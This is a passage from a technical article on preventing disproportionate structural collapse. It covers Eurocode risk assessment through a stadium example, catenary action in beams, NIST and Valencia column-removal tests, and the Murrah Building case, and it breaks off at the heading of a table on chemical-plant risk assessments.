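| Explosion destroys two columns | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

With a full crowd, a partial collapse kills 20 people and a total collapse kills 400. The stand is full for 1 per cent of the year and otherwise empty, so the average death tolls are 0.2 and 4. Multiplying each by the annual probability of that collapse gives a total risk of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.2 + 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ × 4 = 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year, or about one death in 13,000 years. Lorries account for about 60 per cent of this risk.

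This answer is badly wrong if the kitchen is used mainly on match days. If half of all explosions happen while the stand is full, an explosion causes an average of 10 deaths if the collapse is partial and 200 if it is total. The total risk rises to 1.6 × 10⁻³ deaths a year, 20 times the first result, although the structure and the probabilities of collapse are unchanged. Explosions now account for 97 per cent of the risk. CEN warns in a note that consequences can depend strongly on time, and that warning should prevent this kind of mistake.

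The simple average is reasonable for some hazards. Way quotes official British figures of 1 in a million a year for an aircraft crashing into an empty football stadium and 1 in 100 million for a full one. The hundredfold difference is about right for a stadium that is full 1 per cent of the time, because the chance of a crash doesn't depend on whether the stadium is full.

### How much risk is acceptable?

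Annex B recommends keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a principle that needs two limits. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and risks below the lower limit need no action. For risks between the two limits, the designer looks for the best economic solution.

If the stand's risk lies between the limits, the club can compare the cost of each measure with the deaths it would prevent. CEN allows assessors to put a monetary value on a prevented death, taken here as £2 million. Replacing the gas kitchen with an electric one would prevent 1.53 × 10⁻³ deaths a year, which is worth about £153,000 over 50 years before discounting. Bollards in front of all eight columns would be worth at most £4,800. An electric kitchen that costs an extra £50,000 is therefore good value, but the bollards probably are not. If explosions were no more likely on match days, as assumed earlier,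 the electric kitchen would be worth only about £3,000, and the club would reject it.

Average deaths give one accident that kills 400 people the same weight as 400 accidents that kill one each. CEN therefore also describes the F-N curve, which shows the yearly probability F of an accident with more than N casualties. For the stand, the probability is about 1 in 100,000 for more than 10 deaths and about 1 in 280,000 for more than 100. CEN does not provide a limiting curve to compare these with.

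It does give examples of acceptable probabilities in a matrix:

| Severity | Meaning | Example of the highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Sudden collapse with high potential for deaths and injuries | 0.00001 |
| High | Failure of parts, with high potential for partial collapse and some for injury | 0.0001 |
| Medium | Failure of a part, but collapse unlikely and small potential for injury | 0.001 |
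| Low | Local damage | 0.01 |
| Very low | Local damage of small importance | More than 0.1 |

CEN states acceptance criteria as annual frequencies, so the probabilities here are best read as annual. Collapse of the whole stand counts as severe. Lorries cause it with a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵, exactly at the limit, and explosions with a probability of 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, below the limit. Each hazard passes on its own, but their combined probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ would fail. Because CEN classifies each scenario separately, an assessor who divides the hazards finely enough can make every one look acceptable. The matrix also ranks lorries as the worse hazard, although explosions cause nearly all the expected deaths.

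Other published limits would give different results. Way cites an American guide to ship collisions that accepts a collapse frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year for a critical bridge. The stand's risk is almost six times lower than that. Arup reports that, according to the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, society does not normally regulate risks below about 1 in 10 million a year. The stand's risk is 170 times higher than that. Neither figure was meant for stadiums, but a designer who has no official limit has to take one from another source.

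Way says that the authorities or the client should supply the criteria. Arup regards the client as the owner of the risk and says that consulting the client is essential, but that designers rarely do it. But a client who pays for the safety measures has a reason to prefer a lenient limit on risk, and the spectators are not consulted. If the government recommended such a method for general use, Arup wanted it to define the tolerable risk.

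CEN lists several ways to reduce a risk that is too high. The designer can remove the hazard, avoid it by changing the design or use of the building, control it with inspections and warning systems, or provide more strength and alternative routes for the load. A controlled collapse can also be safer for something like a signpost that a car might hit. The assessor then repeats the analysis with the new measures until the result is acceptable.

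The final report should list the consequences and probabilities, the data sources, the main assumptions and the recommended measures. The assessor should also tell everyone with a stake in the building how acceptable the risks are. For the stand, the most important item might be the timing of the explosions, which structural drawings don't show.

### Hazards that nobody can list

The procedure so far depends on the assessor thinking of the right scenarios. CEN acknowledges that it may be less suitable for unforeseeable hazards, and gives design errors, construction errors and unexpected deterioration as examples. For these, Annex B returns to ductility, ties and notional removal. It states the removal check as a limit on the probability that the damaged structure fails under normal loads before repairs are complete:

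P(R < E in T | one element removed) < P_target

R is the resistance of the damaged structure, E is the effect of the loads on it, and T is the repair period. The target depends on the building's normal safety target, the repair period, and the probability that causes outside the ordinary design will remove the element.

Suppose the club wants the chance of losing the whole stand to unlisted causes to be at most 1 in a million per year. If such causes destroy a column once in 10,000 years, the damaged stand can have at most a 0.01 chance of total collapse. In the example the chance was 0.1, so the stand misses the target and needs better alternative routes for the load.

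The frequency of once in 10,000 years is still a guess. If the true frequency is ten times higher, the target should be 0.001 instead of 0.01. However, the assessor now has to guess only one number instead of the frequency, size and effect of every hazard. Engineers can also calculate, or at least approximate, how the stand would behave after losing a column without knowing why the column was lost. For terrorist explosions too, Arup considers this approach more suitable than scenarios, because the probability of such an explosion is hard to define.

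For conventional structures, CEN wants the designer to include all relevant ways the building might collapse, but lets the designer disregard remote causes where justified. It suggests the removal approach as a way to avoid complicated analysis. For very large structures and those using new design concepts or new materials, CEN says the designer should treat the probability of an unspecified cause of failure as substantial and consider scenarios and damage tolerance together.

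This narrows the apparent conflict with JCSS, which advises ignoring the cause of damage in such structures. Under Annex B, even a very detailed study of hazards is incomplete for an unusual Class 3 building unless the designer also considers what happens if a column is lost.

### How engineers carry it out

Engineers rarely work through all the terms of the formula. Arup explains that the nuclear, oil and processing industries can take the failure rates of many components from past records, while structural engineering has much less data that applies from one building to another. It also reports the view of Vrouwenvelder, whose work on tie forces appeared earlier, that rigorous statistical analysis will probably be limited to special cases. *Application of Probabilistic Robustness Framework*, a paper on multi-storey buildings under extreme loads, describes the risk-based approach as widely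 considered the most rational, but finds that engineers have very little practical guidance for it.

For "ordinary" Class 3 buildings, Way recommends sorting likelihood and severity into four or five categories and plotting each hazard on a matrix. The article lists ten hazards to consider:

- aircraft, ship, train and vehicle impact;
- internal and external explosions;
- flooding, landslide, rock fall and lightning.

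Way leaves out deliberate attacks because the Building Regulations concern accidents. He also omits fire, excessive wind, faulty materials, and errors in design or construction, reasoning that conventional practice deals with them. Omitting errors is hard to defend, since Masoero and colleagues name gross errors among the main causes of collapse and CEN includes errors among the hazards in Annex B. According to slides from the Joint Research Centre, the new basic volume of the Eurocodes makes no allowance for gross human errors and relies on management measures to prevent them. An assessment limited to Way's ten hazards therefore depends heavily on inspection during construction, or on structural measures that work whatever the cause.

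Arup's internal guidance of 2006, summarised in its later review, treats errors differently. Its example is a hidden defect that causes a collapse only when the building first carries its full normal load. The surviving structure then has to carry the full load too, so the engineer should not use the lighter loads that codes allow for accidents. Arup's engineers identify possible events and check which critical members each could affect. They also start from the critical members and work back to possible events, which can reveal new hazards. If a hazard would cause a disproportionate collapse and they can't reasonably make the structure withstand it, they concentrate on making the event less likely.

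*Structural robustness of steel framed buildings* (Way, 2011), the Steel Construction Institute's fuller guide, known as P391, gives six worked examples for different classes of building. According to SteelConstruction.info, which summarises the guidance, engineers can often reduce the matrix to four boxes by asking whether the event is likely to happen within the building's design life and whether it would bring down more than 15 per cent of a floor.

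A four-box matrix is quick to use, but it can group events with very different probabilities. Way's article quotes a 1 in 500,000 chance per year that a gas explosion damages the structure of a given British home. For a block of 100 flats, that is about a 1 in 100 chance over 50 years. An aircraft crash with a 1 in a million chance per year has a 1 in 20,000 chance over the same period. Both events are unlikely within the life of the building, so they fall in the same half of the matrix, although the explosion is 200 times more likely.

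In 2009, Harding and Carpenter offered a more graduated approach than Class 2b, which applies one limit whatever the cause. According to Arup, their paper relates deaths and injuries to structural damage, a step that is often one of the hardest in an assessment. It suggests limiting collapse to 70 m² or 15 per cent of the floor for rare events with serious consequences, and shows how a looser limit might be justified for even rarer events. Harding and Carpenter meant their limits only as an illustration, and Arup doubts that the relation between deaths and damage holds for every building.

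Their paper also notes that the British construction safety regulations of 2007 required designers to eliminate hazards or, where they could not, reduce the risks so far as was reasonably practicable. Merely recording the risks in a document would not have met that duty.

Arup's review of 2011 found wide variation in how engineers carried out these assessments and called for authoritative guidance as soon as possible. Its lead author then wrote a manual for the Institution of Structural Engineers. Cormie (2013), in *Manual for the systematic risk assessment of high-risk structures against disproportionate collapse*, sets out 11 steps:

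1. Identify the hazards.
2. Eliminate hazards where possible.
3. Determine the threshold of tolerable risk.
4. Evaluate the risk.
5. Find measures to reduce it.
6. Compare their costs and benefits.
7. Implement the measures.
8. Review the risk that remains.
9. Check how sensitive the assessment is to its assumptions.
10. Review the overall level of risk.
11. Provide information about the remaining risks.

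The order of the steps corrects some of the weaknesses in the stadium example. Setting the threshold before evaluating the risk makes it harder to choose a limit that the building happens to meet. The sensitivity check should expose the assumption about match days, and the review of overall risk should catch cases where two hazards are each within the limit but together exceed it. Cormie's method also covers natural and malicious hazards, which gives it a wider scope than the one in Way's article.

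Arup had recommended a related test from the nuclear industry, in which engineers assume a somewhat larger earthquake than the design requires and check that the structure weakens gradually. If a slightly larger earthquake would cause sudden failure, the design depends too much on an assumed earthquake size that may be wrong.

Because so much is left to judgement, the assessor's competence matters more than it does in a tie calculation. Arup proposed that engineers who assess Class 3 buildings should have to demonstrate suitable qualifications and experience, have an independent engineer check the assessment, or both. It also suggested that fewer buildings might need a risk assessment if a new Class 2C, between 2B and 3, required horizontal ties and a removal check instead. The US Department of Defense already reserves systematic risk assessment for its highest category, critical defence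 assets and key civilian facilities.

### Are the Class 2b measures a minimum?

Approved Document A does not explicitly require Class 3 buildings to include the measures set for lower classes. Arup points out that a designer could comply with the wording of the guidance and build a Class 3 building without even the horizontal ties required in Class 2A. The wording allows for special structures without a conventional frame, where horizontal and vertical ties may be meaningless. Arup still concludes that the government must have intended Class 3 buildings to be at least as robust as those in Class 2B.

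In 2011 Arup proposed wording that would have made Class 3 buildings meet the Class 2b requirements unless the designer showed that another solution was preferable and at least equally robust. The 2013 version of Approved Document A does not include this minimum. It contains an instruction to add the measures for Classes 2a and 2b to those for Class 1, but no similar instruction for Class 3.

The Eurocode comes closer to setting a minimum for Class 3, because its binding clause on failures from an unspecified cause also covers that class. CEN exempts Class 1 from specific measures, but not Class 3. Someone designing a Class 3 building who studied only listed hazards would therefore not comply, though the clause does not require the full set of Class 2b measures.

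Professional advice is clearer. SteelConstruction.info and Way both recommend the Class 2b requirements as a minimum. Arup's internal guidance requires horizontal and vertical ties in every case. The engineer must also show that the ties reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and take further measures if they do not. An engineer who follows this advice uses the risk assessment to find out what the building needs beyond the standard measures.

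### A class above Class 3

The 2023 edition of EN 1990 has a class above CC3, called CC4. The Joint Research Centre's slides describe CC4 as an upper bound in a scheme meant for all types of structure. The slides mention an annex with examples of how to classify structures, but they give no special method for CC4.

The new clause on robustness also adds no further step for CC4 structures to the sequence of ties, removal checks and risk assessment. It applies to structures in general and leaves any extra measures to the authorities or the parties to a project, so the designer of a CC4 structure may face stricter requirements from a national authority.

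CEN has also changed its definition of robustness. In 2006 it was the ability to withstand events "like fire, explosions, impact or the consequences of human error" without disproportionate damage. The new definition refers to "unforeseen adverse events". Because a list of scenarios cannot include unforeseen events, this wording puts the emphasis on damage tolerance.

A footnote in the 2006 standard said that parts of Annex B might move to a future edition of EN 1990. The Joint Research Centre's outline of the new volume lists annexes on quality management, reliability analysis and robustness, but none devoted to risk assessment. In England, the 2013 guidance on Class 3 still refers designers to the 2006 annex, which the British Standards Institution will withdraw with the rest of that standard in March 2028.

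## Do ties and member-removal checks stop collapses from spreading?

Tests suggest that continuous, ductile frames cope fairly well with the loss of a single column, though often by bending rather than by hanging from their ties. Many ordinary steel connections may break before a floor can hang from them. If several columns fail at once, strong connections can make the collapse worse, because the falling part of the building may pull down the part that would have stood.

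### How a floor can hang like a cable

A beam that loses its middle column first resists by bending across the double span. If it isn't strong enough for that, it sags, and its two halves start to pull on the columns at either end, as a loaded washing line pulls on its posts. Engineers call this catenary action, or cable action.

The size of the pull depends on the load, the span and the sag. In the simplest case, the beam has lost all its bending strength at the columns and behaves like two straight bars, joined by a hinge where the middle column used to be. Each bar has a length L and carries a load w per metre, or wL in total. Half of that load goes to each end of the bar, so the hinge receives wL/2 from each side and wL altogether. When the hinge has dropped by a distance δ, a bar with a horizontal pull H also exerts an upward force of Hδ/L on it. The two bars hold up the hinge when:

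2Hδ/L = wL, or H = wL² / 2δ

Halving the sag therefore doubles the pull. The beam in CEN's department store example, used earlier for the tie formulas, spans 6 metres. It supports 5.5 kN/m² on a strip 2.5 metres wide, so the load w is 13.75 kN per metre.

| Sag, δ | Slope, δ/L | Pull, H | Extra length needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.08 | 495 kN | 21 mm |
| 1.0 m | 0.17 | 248 kN | 83 mm |
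| 1.2 m | 0.20 | 206 kN | 119 mm |
| 2.0 m | 0.33 | 124 kN | 325 mm |
| 3.3 m | 0.55 | 75 kN | 848 mm |

The European rules require a 75 kN tie for this beam. On its own, a tie that strong could hold up the floor only after sagging 3.3 metres, which is more than the height of many storeys. Beams in the other direction and the floor slab would share the load, so a real floor could stay up with less sag.

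The beam also has to get longer as it sags. Structural steel starts to yield when it has stretched by about 0.2 per cent, or 12 mm over 6 metres. At a sag of 1 metre, each half of the beam must lengthen by 83 mm. Most of this has to come from the connections, which are usually weaker than the beam and must rotate and stretch without breaking. A connection that is twice as strong but breaks at half the sag holds up no more floor, so strength cannot make up for a lack of rotation.

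The usual design check for steel connections is simpler than this because designers never apply the tying force and the vertical load at the same time, according to the design guide *Steel Buildings in Europe*. In a hanging floor, the connection at the surviving column has to resist both at once. Its vertical load also doubles, from 41 to 83 kN in the example, because it takes on half of the load the lost column carried.

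According to the guide, a tie also often has no anchor at its far end. Designers check that the connection at an outer column can take the tie force, but they don't check the column itself. A beam can hang like a cable only if it is anchored at both ends, so a beam that ran to a lost corner column can't hang this way, and the floor there has to carry its load by bending.

### Tests on frames without a middle column

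The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested full-size pieces of frame to see how far they can sag. Each piece had three columns and two 6.1-metre beams, copied from the outer frame of a ten-storey building. The middle column was a stub with nothing underneath it.

*An Experimental and Computational Study of Steel Moment Connections* (Sadek, Main and colleagues, 2010) describes tests on two steel specimens. One had beams with welded flanges (the wide plates at the top and bottom) and a bolted web (the upright plate between them). The other had flanges narrowed near the columns, an earthquake detail that makes the beam bend there and protects the weld. In each test, a hydraulic ram pushed the stub down at 25 mm a minute until the beams could carry no more. Diagonal braces held the tops of the outer columns, as the floors above would in a real building.

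| | Bolted web | Narrowed flanges |
|---|---|---|
| Sag at failure | 495 mm | 851 mm |
| Rotation at failure | 0.081 radians | 0.140 radians |
| Load on the stub | 890 kN | 1,780 kN |
| Pull in each beam | 667 kN | 2,447 kN |
| Load that this pull can hold up at that slope | 108 kN | 685 kN |

Both connections rotated about twice as far as engineers had expected from earthquake tests. In the first specimen, the bolts sheared one after another and then the bottom flange broke. In the second, a crack started in the narrowed part of the bottom flange and ran up through the web.

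The last row of the table applies the formula above to Sadek and colleagues' measurements. It suggests that cable action carried about 12 per cent of the load in the first specimen and about 40 per cent in the second, or perhaps half if the slope is measured between the points where the beam hinged. Bending carried the rest, although Sadek and colleagues conclude that cable action provided most of the resistance at the end. These frames did well largely because their connections could resist bending, which tie calculations leave out. Neither specimen reached the 0.2 radians that the US Department of Defense requires of ties.

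Reinforced concrete went through an extra stage. In the tests that Lew, Bao and colleagues (2011) describe in *An Experimental and Computational Study of Reinforced Concrete Assemblies*, two cast concrete frames first resisted the load by bending. As the beams cracked and turned, they would have lengthened, but the outer columns held them in place, so they acted like a shallow arch. As they sagged further, they began to pull like cables. Finally, the concrete crushed at the top of the beam and a bottom bar snapped. The researchers pushed the stubs down by at least 1.09 and 1.22 metres, giving slopes of about 0.18 and 0.20. According to NIST's *Structural Robustness Large-Scale Testing*, the joints rotated seven to eight times as far as earthquake data had suggested.

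Frames made from precast concrete pieces did worse. NIST reports that bars broke where they were welded to the middle column, and that the outward thrust of the arch, which had helped the cast frames, cracked the end columns diagonally. The rest of the building would have needed those columns. Thonstad, Weigand and colleagues (2021) proposed different joints to address these weaknesses in *New Connections for Enhancing Robustness of Precast Concrete Frame Structures*. Ammons, Weigand and colleagues (2025) tested new joints, partly to correct the faults in the earlier specimens, in *Experimental evaluation of novel precast concrete beam–to–column moment connections*.

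### Ordinary steel connections

NIST's steel specimens represented part of a building's outer frame, which also resists wind and earthquakes. Inside the building, the beams only have to carry the floors. Builders often attach these beams with a single plate or a pair of bolted angles, which hold up the end of the beam and let it turn slightly. In *Integrity of Steel Single Plate Shear Connections Subjected to Simulated Column Removal*, Weigand and Berman (2013) say it is unknown how well such frames resist the loss of a column, although the system is one of the most common in the United States. Their later paper, *Integrity of Bolted Angle Connections Subjected to Simulated Column Removal* (2015), says that when a floor is left hanging, its connections face rotation and stretching "for which they were not designed".

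Using a detailed computer model, Weigand and Main (2016), in *Enhanced connections for improved robustness of steel gravity frames*, found that after the sudden loss of a column, a floor with conventional connections could hold only 56 per cent of the load that American rules require in that situation. With the loads of CEN's department store, that would be about 3.4 kN/m², barely more than the floor's own weight of 3 kN/m², so the floor might hold when the store is closed but collapse when it is open.

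Weigand and Main then added U-shaped plates with long slotted holes above and below the beam ends. The modelled floor could now carry essentially all of the required load because the redesigned connection could deform and still hold. A designer who only looks up a tie force has no reason to redesign the connection this way.

A concrete floor slab fixed to the beams adds strength, but Main and Sadek (2013) found in *Robustness of Steel Gravity Frame Systems with Single-Plate Shear Connections* that it also reduces how far the connections can rotate. They used their models to check the existing American requirements and proposed a new relation between the floor load and the tie force needed to prevent collapse.

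Other engineers are more confident. *Experimental Evaluation of the Robustness of Single Plate Shear Connections* cites recent studies in which simple connections could withstand the combined rotation and pull needed to help resist collapse. This is compatible with the 56 per cent figure, since a connection can help a great deal without carrying the full load. The disagreement matters most for heavily loaded floors and long spans, where designers have less spare capacity.

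### A building with planned weak points

All these tests were about keeping the floor up after one column had gone. *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation* (Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) looks at what happens when the damage is too great to keep the floor up.

They distinguish small initial failures, after which the rest of the structure can take over the load, from large ones, which inevitably bring down at least part of the building. After a large failure, strong connections pass the pull of the falling part on to columns that are still sound. If those columns break, the parts they support fall and pull on the next columns. The group therefore wanted connections strong enough to bridge a small failure but weak enough to snap before they could break a column:

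force after a small failure < strength of the connection < strength of the column

The group compares this with a lizard that sheds its tail to escape a predator.

#### The two designs

Their building was 15 by 12 metres, with 12 columns and two storeys, each 2.6 metres high. It was made of precast concrete, which is common in hospitals and shopping centres. They prepared one design, H, that followed the new principle and another, C, that followed current codes and guidelines.

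Both designs had the same continuous steel bars along the tops of the beams, with three 25 mm bars in each inner beam and three 20 mm bars in each edge beam, sized with the American tie formula. Each beam rested on a column bracket and was fastened to it by steel pins called dowels. Design H had two 20 mm dowels per connection, while design C had two 32 mm dowels, which contained about 2.6 times as much steel. Design H also had stronger columns, which the group had checked against the largest forces the connections could pass on.

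The group compared the designs in a computer simulation that divided the building into nearly 100,000 small blocks joined by springs. The blocks could separate, fall and hit each other. Both designs survived small failures more severe than those in the building codes. The group then removed a corner column and the columns on either side of it. Design H lost only the area around them, while design C collapsed completely.

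#### The test

The researchers built design H at full size. They placed more than 8,000 sandbags on both floors of the three bays they expected to fall, for a load of 11.8 kN/m². That is about twice the 6 kN/m² that the Eurocodes specify for an accident in such a building. The other bays carried no extra load. According to the simulations, this was a more severe test of the surviving part than loading every bay would have been, because the forces on its columns were less balanced.

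In the first phase, the group slowly lowered the hydraulic jacks under two edge columns, one on either side of a corner. Nothing fell, and there was very little permanent damage. Cable forces appear only when a beam sags by more than its own depth, and the beams over the gaps hardly sagged, so the floor survived by bending. The steel bars that the group had sized as ties worked as ordinary bending reinforcement. The beams in NIST's first steel specimen had also carried most of their load by bending.

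In the second phase, a forklift pulled on a hinged steel column at the corner until it folded. With three neighbouring columns gone, half the building began to fall. It pulled the rest so hard that the columns at the opposite corner started to lift, while an inner column acted as a pivot and took much more compression. Then the continuous bars snapped at the connections along the planned boundary, and the floor reinforcement pulled out of the concrete. The falling half separated from the standing half before any of the remaining columns broke.

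The standing half sprang back, swayed and came to rest. Its greatest sideways movement was comparable to the limits engineers use for an earthquake expected once in 2,500 years. Some of its reinforcement had yielded and it stayed slightly out of line, but the researchers judged that people could have left it safely.

#### How far the result reaches

The test is good evidence that a collapse can stop at a planned boundary. It is weaker evidence against conventional ties, because nobody built design C. Its predicted total collapse comes from the simulation, which the group checked against the real collapse of design H. Design C also had weaker columns and stronger dowels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from each. Stronger columns alone might have saved part of design C.

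The result also depends on the load. The researchers calculated that, after losing these three columns, design H would start to collapse at 7.0 kN/m². The whole building might have stayed up at the Eurocodes' normal accidental load of 6 kN/m², so they needed a heavier load to start the collapse they wanted to study. In a real building, greater damage or poor construction could also start such a collapse, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

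Design H kept enough continuity to comply with the American tie formula and to survive the loss of two columns before it broke along the boundary. The conflict between tying a building together and dividing it therefore seems to be one of degree, and the designer needs both a minimum and a maximum connection strength. The tie rules set only the minimum, and a cautious designer who doubles that minimum may make a large collapse worse.

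José Adam, one of the researchers, told ZME Science for *How a lizard tail inspired a new building system* that to find the upper limit, designers would have to examine many failure scenarios with detailed simulations that are not in common use. His group was developing simpler procedures. *Buildings that include weak points on purpose withstand more damage*, a release from ICITECH, the university's research institute, gives the project's end date as 2026. The method also needs tests on taller buildings, where the falling part would land on more floors and the lower columns would carry more weight.

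Real collapses offer some support for planned boundaries in long, low structures. Part of the Pentagon fell after the 2001 attack, and part of a terminal at Charles de Gaulle Airport fell in 2004, but neither collapse spread through the whole building.

### The Murrah Building

The Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City was a nine-storey office block with a reinforced concrete frame, built between 1974 and 1976. On its north side, a large third-floor beam, called a transfer girder, carried the columns above, so the architects could use fewer, more widely spaced columns at street level. On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb equivalent to about 1.8 tonnes of TNT exploded less than 5 metres from one of those street-level columns.

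The explosion itself destroyed about 4 per cent of the building's floor area, according to Lew in *Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building*, and the collapse that followed raised the loss to 42 per cent. The attack killed 168 people, and Corley and Sturm (2001), in *Forensic Engineering*, attribute up to 90 per cent of the deaths to the progressive collapse.

The designers of the Murrah Building in Oklahoma City had complied with the codes of their time, which did not require them to consider explosions or earthquakes there. NIST's *Oklahoma City Bombing 1995* reports that investigators found the frame could not have redistributed the load after losing even one ground-level column, because the neighbouring columns would have failed under the extra load. A member-removal check would therefore have exposed the weakness even if no one had considered a truck bomb. The European version of the check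 would also have required the designers to test the building without its transfer girder, because the girder supported columns.

The number of columns the bomb destroyed is less certain. NIST writes that the blast immediately destroyed three of the columns under the girder. In *Murrah Building Bombing Revisited* (2006), Osteraas used debris patterns and thousands of rescue photographs to suggest that the blast may have destroyed only one. On his account, three others buckled because the blast had removed the floors and beams that held them upright. That would make the floors as important as the columns, and Osteraas recommends considering structural "fuses", parts that fail early to protect the critical ones.

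Byfield and Paramasivam (2011), in *Murrah Building Collapse*, calculated which columns the blast would have broken if the building had had an ordinary row of columns instead of a transfer girder. They found that the collapse would have been about as large, although many accounts blame the girder for its size. They attribute the size to the glazed front and open-plan floors, and to the lack of other routes for the load after several columns had failed. If they are right, a rule against transfer girders would not have saved the building, although the girder did make each street-level column more important.

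Engineers have also calculated how stronger versions of the building would have performed. Reinforcing details from earthquake zones would have reduced the collapsed area by 50 to 80 per cent, according to NIST. Lew describes a later study that designed several schemes against earthquakes, with no special allowance for bombs, and then applied the same explosion to them:

| Scheme | Share of floor area lost |
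|---|---|
| Original building | 42% |
| New walls inside the building | 31–34% |
| New walls with large openings along the north face | 4% |
| Larger beams and columns along the north face | 4% |

In the calculations, the two schemes on the north face limited the damage to what the blast itself caused. New walls inside the building helped much less because they were far from the columns that failed. These results were calculated rather than tested, and they rest on rough assumptions, such as that falling debris doubles the load. Larger columns may also have survived the blast better, so some of the benefit probably came from strength rather than from new routes for the load.

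The Murrah Building collapse supports half of the Valencia group's argument, because it began with the loss of several columns, more than the codes require designers to consider. But the usual explanation for its spread is that the frame had too little continuity and ductility. Investigators did not report strong connections pulling down sound columns, so the case is a reason to tie buildings together better, at least up to the point where the ties endanger the columns.

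The British and European rules are not meant for such attacks, but the case is still relevant to accidents, because a large gas explosion or a heavy vehicle can also damage neighbouring columns at once.

### What the removal of one member leaves out

A designer could extend the check to pairs of columns. The earlier ten-storey example with 240 column lengths would have 380 pairs of direct neighbours if the columns stood in four rows of six, and a computer could easily check them all. Making the building pass is much harder, because a beam that has lost two supports in a row spans three times the original distance. The same load per metre then produces nine times the bending moment, compared with four times for a single loss.

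The simplest checks also treat the loss as gradual, as NIST did in its tests. In an explosion the column disappears almost at once, and the floor picks up speed as it drops. If the column carried a load W and the floor comes to rest after moving a distance δ, the load releases energy Wδ. An elastic floor, whose resistance grows steadily from zero to a final force F, absorbs Fδ/2. The two energies must be equal, so F is 2W, twice the force in a gradual removal.

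Ductility reduces this penalty. A floor that yields at a constant force and can deflect to five times its yield deflection needs a strength of only 1.11W. A brittle floor that passes a gradual removal check may therefore fail in a real accident that a ductile floor with little more strength could survive. The speed of removal also matters. Building 4.0 CRC's *Design for resisting progressive collapse for mid-rise light gauge steel buildings* (2026) examines how the time taken to remove a wall changes the dynamic factor in buildings with thin steel studs, and gives methods for designing their ties and alternative load paths.

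Falling debris is the most serious omission. Under the European limit, part of two adjacent storeys may collapse if the floor below can carry the debris. In CEN's department store, each floor weighs 5.5 kN/m², including its share of goods and people. If one floor came to rest gently on the next, the lower floor would have to carry 11 kN/m², including its own weight. Its ordinary design load is 1.35 × 3 + 1.5 × 5 = 11.55 kN/m², so it would pass.

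But the upper floor doesn't come down gently. If it falls 3 metres, hits an equally heavy floor and moves on together with it, half of its energy goes into the impact. The lower floor has to absorb the other half. If it can sag by half a metre before breaking, the resistance it needs is:

5.5 × (2 + 3 / (2 × 0.5)) = 27.5 kN/m²

That is 2.4 times the lower floor's design load. If the lower floor breaks, two floors fall on the next one, which is how the collapse at Ronan Point spread downwards. The calculation overestimates the load where the upper floor stays attached at one side and swings down, or breaks up and lands in pieces, but it shows why a floor that can carry the weight of debris may still break when the debris falls on it.

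*Building Collapse*, a hazard description from the UN disaster agency UNDRR, lists six types of progressive collapse. A removal check is best suited to the zipper type, in which each lost member overloads its neighbours. It is much less informative about the pancake type, in which floors fall onto the floors below, or the domino type, in which one toppling part knocks over or pulls down the next.

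### A benchmark instead of a forecast

Defenders of the check can reply that it is a benchmark, so omissions that would ruin a prediction of accidents matter less. Car makers crash their cars into a standard barrier at a set speed, although few drivers hit anything quite like it, because a car that does well in that test usually does well in other crashes. Removing one column likewise gives every designer the same damage to design for, whatever the cause. To pass, the building needs continuous reinforcement, ductile joints and more than one route for the load, which also help in many other accidents.

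The calculations for the Murrah Building support this defence. In the calculations, the new north face limited the collapse after a bomb, although the engineers had designed it for earthquakes. Protection against one standard threat also worked against a very different one, provided it was in the right part of the building.

In the Valencia simulations, designs H and C both passed the benchmark and survived more damage than it includes. But after the loss of three columns, half of one building stayed standing while the other collapsed completely. A single-column check would not have revealed this difference. For buildings that could plausibly lose several columns at once, a designer could keep the usual check and also work out where the collapse would stop if a whole group of columns were removed, accepting that part of the building would fall.

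## Is a risk assessment a stronger requirement than fixed rules?

The British and European rules require more work from designers in each higher class. In Class 3, designers also change method and study the hazards of the particular building instead of following a set procedure. Extra work doesn't always make a building safer, so Class 3 buildings may not be the best protected. How well a risk assessment protects them depends largely on whether different assessors would reach similar answers, which European researchers have tested with assessments of chemical plants. The US Department of Defense instead adds fixed checks as the consequences of a collapse grow, even for its most important buildings.

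### What a study of one building can find

Fixed rules are written for fairly ordinary buildings. For example, the Department of Defense's *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (UFC 4-023-03, 2009) normally lets designers of framed buildings rely on ties only if there are at least four bays (the areas of floor between neighbouring columns) in each direction. Such a frame has at least 25 columns. The stadium stand in the earlier example had eight, so the tie rules would not have suited it.

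A removal check, in which the designer removes columns on paper, would have worked for the stand, but it would have covered only the structure. It would not have shown the designer that most of the risk came from a gas kitchen that was busiest on match days, or that the best remedy was an electric kitchen.

JCSS defends studying individual hazards on similar grounds. It argues that designers of conventional structures can reduce risk most economically by matching each measure to a cause: sprinklers for fire, barriers for vehicles, relief openings for explosions, quality assurance for errors, and maintenance for deterioration. A removal check does not count any of these measures. JCSS also presents the opposing argument, that refined analysis is pointless because nobody ever covers every cause, but finds it less rational for ordinary buildings.

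Harding and Carpenter favoured a holistic assessment for Class 3 buildings, and hoped that their 2009 paper would lead engineers to agree on how to do one. Without that agreement, two competent engineers assessing the same building could ask quite different questions.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

In about 1990 the Joint Research Centre ran a benchmark exercise in which several teams assessed the same ammonia installation. It had a sea terminal, a tank for 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia, a pipeline and pressurised storage. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the aims were to compare methods, models and data, and to find the size and sources of the uncertainties. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned two assessments, which according to CORDIS were a fast one with the default settings of Technica's software and a detailed one with more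 data prepared by hand.

A second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 on a very similar plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The seven teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and Britain's safety regulator. They received the same documents, visited the site together, asked the staff questions and agreed on common assumptions. Six teams calculated probabilities. The seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause an accident.

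All six teams considered the same list of accidents. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly frequencies they assigned to some of these accidents.

| Accident | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
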